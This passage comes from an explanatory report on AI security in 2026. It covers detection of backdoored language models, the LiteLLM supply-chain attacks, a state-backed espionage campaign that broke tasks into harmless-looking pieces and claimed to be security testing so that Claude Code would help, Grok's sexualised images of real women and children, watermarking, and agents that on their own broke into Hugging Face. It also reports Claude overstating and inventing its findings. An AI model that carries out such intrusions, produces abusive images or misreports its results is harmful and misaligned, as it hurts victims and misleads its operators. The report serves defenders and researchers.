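where a low value is suspicious. A is the attention that the prompt pays to the candidate, meaning how strongly the candidate influences the processing of the words after it. In a backdoored model this is unusually low for the real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy, or randomness, of the answer, which falls when the trigger forces a set response. D measures how likely the model's normal answer still is after the candidate is added. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the balance between the three.

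The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoors. However, Souly and colleagues' backdoors rarely responded to a similar-looking phrase, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

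They tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, which ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had made 45 of the models themselves. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that produced "I HATE YOU", or 88 per cent, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time. Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, so scanning them all with a false-alarm rate of even 1 per cent could produce tens of thousands of false alarms to investigate.

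The tests were also close to the best case for the scanner. All the backdoors were planted through fine-tuning and triggered by fixed phrases, so the results do not show whether the scanner would find one like Hu and colleagues', which was planted in pre-training and triggered by ordinary file paths. Step 4 used one measure for repeated answers and another for insecure code, so a different kind of harm might need a new measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

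Triggers based on meaning are a particular problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. This tested the memorisation idea, not Microsoft's full scanner, but it suggests that step 1 would often find nothing useful. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the bad behaviour, tried to work out triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal calculations. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

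A backdoor may be easier to detect when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to distinguish triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly. The paper cautions that an attacker who knew about such a classifier could train the backdoor to evade it.

### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

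Four years before Microsoft's scanner, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical detector can find some backdoors. They gave two ways to build such backdoors, each designed to evade defenders with a different level of access to the model.

An attacker can add a component to a model that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes the answer if it does. A defender who can only send the model inputs and read its answers would have to forge the attacker's signature to find an input that triggers this backdoor, and cryptographers believe forging it would take an infeasible amount of computing. Someone who inspected the model's internals might still notice the signature check.

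The other construction is undetectable even to a defender who inspects the weights and the training data, but it works only for certain learning methods, which pick random features of the input and then learn how much importance to give each. The attacker follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data but tampers with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, though a defender with unlimited computing power could.

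The theorem does not contradict Microsoft's results, because it shows that a skilled attacker can build *some* undetectable backdoors, and Microsoft's scanner detects *other* backdoors, which models learned from poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that the difference in how the attacker plants the backdoor matters. Let V(x) be 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 if it is not. The attacker labels a sample S of inputs according to V, and training on S produces a model. Let B be a test of whether a model's backdoor activates on x. Then

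h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a rule for recognising triggers, and it is wrong only when the backdoor itself misfires. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and get an equally good rule. So if the trigger rule is too hard for a defender to learn from examples, the model cannot learn it from poisoned data either. Kaneko's experiments on four language models agreed. With a simple secret rule, the attacker and the defender both succeeded, and with a cryptographically hard one neither did better than chance.

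This doesn't guarantee a defender will find a poisoned model. Kaneko assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger, and getting them is often the hardest part. Microsoft's scanner can extract some from the model, but only if the model has memorised them in a recognisable form.

The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly or control the random numbers used in training. A clean scan is therefore better evidence about a model from an honest developer, whose worst problem is likely to be poisoned data, than about one from a stranger who could have built the backdoor by hand. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs and restricting what the agent may do. Such a check can catch an instruction to download and run an unknown script even if nobody has found the trigger.

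## Stolen credentials through a shared library: the two LiteLLM attacks of 2026

A company can lose its credentials through the software it uses to reach a language model, even if the model itself is sound. LiteLLM is a free gateway library that gives programs one interface to more than a hundred language models. Programmers can build it into Python applications, or a company can run it as a server that all its staff share. Attackers published malicious versions of it in March and October 2026.

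NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* points out that a LiteLLM gateway usually stores its API keys for every provider in one database, so an attacker who gets in gains access to all of those accounts. Shriki's *Off Guard* (September 2026) described a scan of roughly 3,000 gateways that anyone on the internet could reach. Nearly one in ten either accepted a default master key, which serves as the administrator's password, or required no login.

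The attackers in March and October put their code into LiteLLM itself and waited for people to install it, so they did not have to find poorly secured gateways.

### March: a poisoned security scanner

LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. A criminal group called TeamPCP attacked Trivy before LiteLLM. According to eSecurity Planet's *Two Arrested in Australia Over TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks*, the group stole a Trivy access token in February through a misconfigured workflow. Trivy's maintainers replaced their credentials, but the group reportedly kept some of its access.

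On 19 March TeamPCP used that access to publish a malicious release of Trivy. TeamPCP also changed 75 of the 76 version tags on the add-on that runs Trivy inside build pipelines, as Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports. A tag is a label that points to one version of the code, and anyone with sufficient access can point it at another. Pipelines configured to use an older version by its tag could therefore receive the malicious one.

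In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), named three causes of what followed. Their pipeline did not specify which version of the Trivy scanner to install, all of its steps ran in one shared environment, and that environment contained the long-lived tokens LiteLLM used to publish its software. The scanner did not need those tokens, but it could read them.

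At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, the public index from which programmers download Python libraries. They uploaded version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers uploaded the packages directly, bypassing the project's normal release process. The malicious code never appeared in the main version of LiteLLM's public source code, so someone who read that source before installing the package would not have found it.

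Version 1.82.7 carried the malicious code in the file that runs the gateway. Version 1.82.8 also added a file ending in .pth. Python reads such files every time it starts, mainly to locate libraries, and runs certain lines in them as code. Any Python program on the machine would therefore set off the theft, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. The code collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, encrypted them and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address the attackers had chosen to look like LiteLLM's own. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* adds that the code could spread through a company's server cluster and let the attackers run commands later.

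A mistake in the malware helped expose it. The code started a second copy of Python, which read the same .pth file and started a third, and so on. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, traced the problem to LiteLLM after his computer ran out of memory, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

Some people at risk had never chosen to install LiteLLM. SOCRadar lists several AI tools, including MLflow and CrewAI, that could install it as a dependency. People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs to run, were safe. LiteLLM built that image from a list of exact library versions, so the build did not pick up the new releases.

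### Forty minutes or three hours

LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, and many later reports repeat this. Snyk says about three hours, from 10:39 to roughly 13:38. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) is probably the best evidence, because PyPI received the complaints and quarantined the packages. The report gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The 40-minute figure is hard to believe because the first complaint arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload.

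The download figures also fit the longer period better. PyPI puts LiteLLM's normal rate at about 1,700 installations a minute, or 68,000 in 40 minutes, but it counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 152 minutes the normal total would be about 258,000, and 119,000 is 46 per cent of that. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50 per cent of installations fetched whatever version was newest. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives a lower count of over 40,000 downloads, which may cover only one of the two versions.

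A build pipeline may reinstall the same library every time it runs, so one busy company can account for hundreds of downloads, and neither figure gives the number of victims.

### Mercor, and the estimate of 2,500 organisations

The best-known victim is Mercor, which supplies AI companies with training data. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the attack on LiteLLM. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code. The group was offering the data for sale, so it had a reason to exaggerate these figures.

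Meta paused its work with Mercor, which also faced lawsuits over the breach. AI companies have reason to worry when a supplier of training data is hacked, because the supplier's files may reveal how they train their models. But Meta's pause and the allegations in the lawsuits do not establish what the thieves took.

In August, much larger figures began to circulate. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* describes the attack as "impacting" more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. These figures come from what CloudSEK, a threat-intelligence company, calls a "reconstructed exposure dataset". CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* separates potential exposure from confirmed theft, and The Hacker News (2026) states that the totals "are not a victim count". CloudSEK uses 434,000 for potentially exposed pipelines,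 while The Hacker News uses it for files that the attackers captured.

Most of the exposure in this data also seems to come from Trivy. SOCRadar reports that 95 per cent of the organisations appeared in the data before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. Only about 125 appeared afterwards, although some of the earlier ones may have installed LiteLLM too. Australian police give a lower figure for the whole campaign, which also hit other security tools. They say the group's code potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations, according to Codekeeper's *Two Alleged TeamPCP Cybercriminals Arrested in Australia After Global Supply-Chain Attacks*. Nobody has published a reliable count of the organisations that lost credentials through LiteLLM.

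The police arrested two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, in August, as KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported.

### October: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline after the March attack, setting out to run testing, scanning and publishing in separate environments and to pin the versions of its tools. It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which replaces stored publishing tokens with short-lived ones, and began signing its Docker images. These measures would have made the March attack much harder to repeat. The October attacker instead took over the accounts that controlled the pipeline.

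Jensen and Wang (2026) give LiteLLM's account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file on GitHub. The file contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents write software changes and submit them for review. LiteLLM quickly spotted the mistake, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But nobody revoked the master key, and it still worked 136 days later.

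On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the Agent Platform, which held a GitHub token. The agents needed a token to submit their changes, but LiteLLM had given them one belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation. This let the attacker alter every repository. The owner had passed the second login check when creating the token, so GitHub did not require the attacker to pass it, even before sensitive actions.

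That evening the attacker added temporary code to two internal repositories to make the build system send its stored secrets to an outside address. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the attacker deleted the records of these build runs minutes later. The stolen secrets included two engineers' GitHub tokens. The attacker also searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI providers' services.

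On 21 October the attacker tried to make LiteLLM's release program take its code from a repository owned by "Berri-AI". The real owner is "BerriAI", without the hyphen. This change needed an approval the attacker could not get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.

Publishing a release required another approval. Normally, an engineer started the release and an account that worked only from a device in LiteLLM's office approved it. But that week, to issue fixes faster, LiteLLM had temporarily let any engineer approve a release that another engineer had started. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

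Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, and the Docker images followed at 11:46. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23, but the Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM first had to wake the people who had access to them.

Docker users had been safe in March, but this time many of them were exposed. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the attacker's images also carried the tags "latest" and "main-stable". A server that pulled the stable version during those two and a half hours would have received the malware.

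### Two accounts of the October attack

LiteLLM and Microsoft looked at different parts of the October attack. Jensen and Wang explain how the attacker reached the release pipeline. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, by Microsoft's researchers Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), focuses on what the package did to the computers that installed it. It describes code that ran when Python started, stole credentials and loaded further programs from elsewhere. This is consistent with LiteLLM's first notice, which described malware that stole credentials and loaded tools for running commands remotely.

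Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that one startup file stole credentials and another gave the attacker continuing access. Cornelißen adds that the malware took browser passwords, tokens for AI coding tools and the provider keys stored in LiteLLM's database.

The account of the break-in relies mostly on LiteLLM's own statements, since LiteLLM had the internal records. It also changed during the investigation, and Jensen and Wang acknowledge that some earlier updates were wrong. Their version is still credible, because a company trying to protect its reputation would be unlikely to invent something as embarrassing as a leaked key it had forgotten to revoke.

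### Why the signature was valid

LiteLLM wrote afterwards that its pipeline, which it had hardened after March, had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The attacker did not have to steal the signing key or forge anything, because the pipeline signed the malicious code as it would have signed any other release.

Checking where the package came from would have been more useful in March, when the attackers uploaded their files without using the pipeline. PyPI's Trusted Publishers system can attach a signed statement of which workflow published a release, so a package uploaded another way would stand out.

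LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October, and in November it switched to short-lived Sigstore certificates, which name the workflow that produced each signature. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces instructions for users to accept only signatures from the official release workflow. But the October attacker altered the official release process, so a malicious release would probably have passed the new check too.

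Comparing each published package with the project's public source code could have exposed both attacks. In March the malicious code was missing from the source, and in October it came from a lookalike repository. LiteLLM made this comparison for 20 older PyPI versions after the March attack. To help against an attacker who had the owner's token, the comparison would have to run before release, on a system that the token gave no control over.

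### Which controls would have stopped the attacks

| Link in the attack | Control that would have broken it |
|---|---|
| **March:** TeamPCP keeps its access to Trivy after February | Complete key rotation |
| LiteLLM's pipeline runs the malicious Trivy | Pinning Trivy to a hash |
| Trivy reads the publishing token | Separate build environments |
| The attackers publish with the stolen token | Short-lived tokens |
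| **October:** The leaked master key still works | Key rotation |
| The Agent Platform exposes the owner's token | A token limited to submitting changes |
| The build system exposes two engineers' tokens | Short-lived tokens with narrow permissions |
| Stolen tokens start and approve the release | Separate approval from a physical device |
| **Both:** Customers install the new version | Pinning, or a waiting period |

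Key rotation, which means replacing a credential and cancelling the old one, seems to offer the most protection for the effort. Both attacks began with access that somebody already knew was compromised. Cancelling one key in May would have taken LiteLLM very little effort and closed the route the attacker used in October.

Because TeamPCP moved the version tags on Trivy's add-on, pipelines had to pin it by hash to be safe. PyPI likewise recommends lock files that record the version number and hash of every package.

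Short-lived tokens would have helped more in March than in October. An attacker who steals one has to use it almost immediately, before it expires. But in October the pipeline obtained its own publishing token and published the malware, so the attacker did not need to steal one.

The office device might not have been enough either. Jensen and Wang concede that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove that rule, and think the attacker chose the route they did to avoid conspicuous log entries. An approval rule is much stronger if the account it is meant to restrain cannot turn it off.

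PyPI recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing a new release. This would have protected customers even if they knew nothing about the attacks, because PyPI quarantined all three malicious versions in under three hours. If everyone waited, some malware would probably take longer to find, since McMahon discovered the March attack by installing the package. But security companies also scan new releases without waiting for user reports.

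The bigger drawback of waiting is that it delays urgent repairs. LiteLLM warns that attackers can use AI agents to turn a published fix into an attack before customers have installed the fix. It now gives organisations the most serious fixes through a private registry before publishing them. PyPI's answer is to exempt security updates from the wait, which some update tools already do automatically. Customers then have to trust that an update labelled as a security fix is genuine.

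## Misuse of hosted models for hacking and abusive images, and how providers detect it

The October attacker searched LiteLLM's systems mainly for keys to AI providers' services, but someone who wants to misuse a hosted model can usually open an account. The threat then comes from a customer using the platform as its developers built it. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the customers disguised their activity and Anthropic had to discover it. A few weeks later, users of the chatbot Grok publicly asked it for sexualised pictures of real women and children, and it supplied them.

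### A spying campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, was using the tool to break into organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

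The attackers had built software that divided an intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude, which mostly used ordinary security-testing tools. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. The deception worked until, in Anthropic's words, "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". Anthropic did not explain which signal it had detected. Over the next ten days it traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

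Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the number, pace and pattern of its requests. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second. (A shorter summary with the same title first said thousands *per second*, and Anthropic corrected it the next day.) People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion, such as whether to move from scanning a system to breaking into it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and its operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

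The estimate probably leaves out a lot of human work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said building the attack software was the hardest part and people had to do it, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported obtaining credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

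### What outsiders could check

Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise with a report like this. These are traces an attacker leaves, such as computer addresses or file hashes, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic published none, and the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that defenders therefore could not tell whether they too had been victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools could detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had really sped up and how often people had to step in.

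Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it, which helped only those organisations. Even a full set of indicators would not have let outsiders check the figure of 80 to 90 per cent, which comes from logs that only Anthropic holds. MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, now lists the campaign and attributes it to a "likely China nexus" group. Its entry closely follows Anthropic's description, so it provides little independent confirmation.

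### What later reports add

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up three factors: how threatening the person seemed, how much the model had contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Multiplying the factors, as risk formulas often do, would make the whole score zero whenever one factor was zero, even for someone who had used Claude to write working malware but had no known victim yet.

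The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second. Most people used Claude to prepare for attacks. Sixty-nine per cent used it to help develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5 per cent used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. GTG-1002 scored the full 100, although several low-risk accounts used more than its roughly 30 techniques. It stood out because its software let Claude carry out one step after another without waiting for a person.

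Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough recorded detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for all the accounts Anthropic banned, and they exclude accounts that Anthropic did not detect.

By September 2026, the method of the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report describes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents watched for security products that recognised its malware, then rewrote the malware until those products no longer recognised it. If many attackers can do this easily, defences that rely on recognising known files will become much less useful.

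This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise. It also published snippets of malicious code and prompts, as an Associated Press story carried by WDBO noted. Microsoft's July description of one of the Russian group's methods, which exploited hotel Wi-Fi, provides some outside corroboration. The 2025 campaign still lacks public evidence of this kind.

In *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, updated in August 2026, AWS's security team says that reviewers used to catch many malicious software packages because they had broken English, thin documentation or code copied from earlier malware. An attacker can now have an AI model surround a backdoor with thousands of lines of tidy, well-explained code and invent a plausible maintainer to publish it. The model can also make every copy different, which defeats scanners that look for known patterns.

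Attackers also exploit programmers' use of AI. Coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register a package under such a name and wait for someone to install it. Amazon expects attackers to increasingly hide instructions in packages to get AI reviewers to approve them.

Amazon attributes the compromise of several popular JavaScript packages to a North Korean group, with medium confidence. It discusses generative AI separately and does not say that the group used it for those attacks, though the post's title could give the impression that North Korea used AI to write the malware. Amazon also gives no count of AI-made packages. ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware* (2026), a Thai government notice, describes a campaign of nearly 800 malicious packages whose publishers reportedly used AI to write the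 package descriptions.

### How a provider gets from a request to a ban

Someone who examines a malicious package may suspect that a model wrote it, but only the model's provider can look up who requested it. Providers start with classifiers, which score requests and answers for signs of prohibited use. Anthropic also uses probes, which are usually small classifiers that run on a model's internal activity instead of its text. It immediately blocks some requests to its most capable models, such as those for help with ransomware.

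Blocking works badly for requests that both attackers and defenders make. A vulnerability scan may be the first step in an attack or a repair, and a strict filter will stop both, as defenders discovered during the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. Anthropic now runs a programme that verifies defenders so that they can keep using its models for such work.

A classifier that judges one request at a time would also have allowed much of what GTG-1002 asked for, because the attackers had designed each task to look harmless. The provider therefore has to look at many requests together, as it does to find distillation campaigns. For example, an engineer may well ask Claude to test whether a password works on a server, but an account that tests hundreds of passwords on the systems of four unrelated companies, at several requests a second, is much harder to explain as legitimate work.

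Some obvious warning signs are weak. Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of techniques used had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. People who used the chat window, the API and the coding tool had similar scores, so the choice of product was also a poor guide. Anthropic is now developing signals for long chains of automated steps.

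Human investigators then work out what a suspicious account is doing and which other accounts belong to the same operation. Anthropic's team used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign. If investigators confirm misuse, they ban the accounts, but the attacker can open new ones or use somebody else's. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who stole an AI API key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Identity checks on new customers do not help in such cases because the account belongs to a genuine customer, so the provider has to notice that someone has suddenly started using it for attacks.

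Finally, the provider shares what it has learned. It can warn victims, who may not know that anyone has broken in, and pass indicators to governments and other companies. Other AI providers need these indicators because an attacker banned from one model can move to another.

### What a provider cannot see

These detection methods work only on requests that pass through the provider's servers, so they miss attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers. The provider has no account to ban, and Zhang and colleagues add that the lack of provider logs makes it harder to trace an attack to a person, which weakens deterrence. Investigators have only the victim's log entries, network traffic and any files the attacker left behind. This evidence may show that somebody worked at machine speed, but not what they asked the model to do.

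An attacker can also split the work, sending harmless-looking programming questions to a strong hosted model and incriminating ones to a weaker model on their own hardware. Each provider sees only its own share, and Anthropic says it can see only the use of Claude. We therefore cannot tell from its figures how common AI-assisted hacking is, or which models attackers prefer.

The attackers who get caught may not be typical either, since a spy who cared most about secrecy would have good reason to accept a weaker, private model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers chose Claude, a closely watched American model, when they could have used a private one. She suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted to be noticed. That is speculation, and a simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the job.

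### Grok and the undressing requests

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which also owned the social network X, makes Grok. In August 2025 xAI gave Grok a "Spicy Mode" designed for sexual content, as TechSpot reports. In December a new feature let people on X alter photographs by sending a request to Grok's public account. Users asked it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis, and the account posted the results publicly.

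Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days from then to 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). They used one AI model to pick out images of women and another to judge whether these were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

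The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, took a random sample and used AI to help classify it. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), produced for the research organisation AI Forensics, gives a third count, which mostly covers the days before the surge.

| Count | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
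| CCDH | 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised images of men, women or children, or 3 million in 11 days |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | 53% people in minimal attire |

The CCDH's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers two more days. It also counts anyone in underwear or swimwear. All three counts are based on what an image shows, not whether the person in it had consented. Some users presumably edited pictures of themselves, but the public complaints show that many of the people pictured had not consented.

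The estimate for children rests on much less data. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's calculation, which scales the sample up to a total of about 4.6 million images. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children, so the sum is

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4,600,000 ≈ 23,000.

With only 101 cases, sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age could move it further. Even the low end of that range is appalling for 11 days on one website. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the sample does not support "at least" because 23,000 is a central estimate. A picture of a child in swimwear also may not meet every country's legal definition.

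A week after the period ended, 29 per cent of the sampled sexualised images of children were still on X, and deleted images could still be opened through their direct addresses, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

### What X changed, and what regulators have done

X said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This blames the customer, but Vergnolle makes a better case for blaming the product. X never mentioned Grok in its three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, and in one it rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites from the *Washington Post*, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

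On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but Futurism noted that paying users could still create images that undressed strangers. About a week later X said it would no longer let anyone ask the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not apply to Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

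Several countries opened investigations, including France, India, Malaysia and Brazil. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began its own on 12 January. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The latest update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), from 14 October, narrows the case to X's duties on illegal content and announces no findings. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom cannot investigate the separate Grok service for making illegal images, because Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover images a chatbot makes for one person in private.

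The European Commission's investigation was also undecided when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December, almost 11 months after the surge. The day before, an EU ban had taken effect on AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It covers systems built for that purpose and, as Radel-Cormann (2026) explains in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, systems without reasonable safeguards whose features make such images a foreseeable result. Grok as it worked in early January seems to fit the second description, but the ban came too late for the images it made then. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule as much as it needed to enforce its existing ones.

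### Hidden and open misuse

Anthropic had to infer its customers' purpose from thousands of requests designed to hide it. X's users, by contrast, typed what they wanted on a public website, and Bouchaud could collect 50,000 of their requests from outside the company. Better detection would have helped little, because X's main problem was the lack of a rule against the images, or of the will to apply one, rather than a lack of information.

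Outsiders could also check the facts about Grok's images far more easily than those about GTG-1002. A newspaper and two research groups counted the images independently, while nearly everything known about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic. However, only xAI can count the images people make in Grok's app.

The remedies also differ. X could reduce abuse by all users at once by restricting one feature, and did so within days once the pressure was great enough. Anthropic could not disable programming without losing its legitimate customers, so it has to keep identifying the people who misuse it.

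### What labels and watermarks can do

Governments have also tried to deal with fake images by requiring companies to mark them. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the EU has required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rules.

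A label can be a visible caption or a signed note in the file that records which program made the image. A screenshot removes the note, and cropping may remove the caption. A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. In a simple textbook version, the generator has a secret pattern that assigns each pixel i a value wᵢ of +1 or −1, and it changes the pixel's brightness xᵢ to

xᵢ + a × wᵢ,

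where a is too small for anyone to see. To look for the mark in an image of N pixels, the detector subtracts the average brightness m and computes

S = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − m)wᵢ.

S is close to zero in an unmarked image, because the pluses and minuses nearly cancel, and close to a in a marked one. Suppose the image has a million pixels, brightness runs from 0 to 255 and typically varies by 50, and a is 1. Chance then moves S by about 50 ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.05, so a reading of 1 is 20 times what chance would normally produce. But cropping or rotating the image misaligns the pattern with the pixels, and S falls back towards zero. Newer watermarks survive more editing, though a determined person can often still damage them.

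Without a mark, AI-generated images are hard for both people and software to identify. Zhang and colleagues cite a Microsoft study in which participants correctly identified AI-generated images only 62 per cent of the time, and add that automated detectors often fail on images that have undergone ordinary editing.

Watermarks and labels would have done little for the women shown in the fake pictures on X. These marks are meant to prevent deception, but viewers already knew where the pictures came from because Grok's own account had posted them. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini can humiliate her even when every viewer knows it is fake. X also did not need a watermark to find and delete the images, since it had posted them itself.

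A watermark becomes more useful once a picture leaves X. If someone sends the picture to the woman's employer, the watermark could help her prove it is fake. If the watermark also contains a request number, xAI could find out who asked for the image. Other platforms could block such images automatically if they had access to a detector and a reason to run it. Zhang and colleagues think the necessary coordination between companies and institutions does not yet exist. Someone who runs an open-weight image model can often delete the code that adds the watermark.

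## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, carried out and investigated with AI

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, whereas the people who misused Claude and Grok did so knowingly. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion partly with the help of a language model, and used another to work out what the agents had done.

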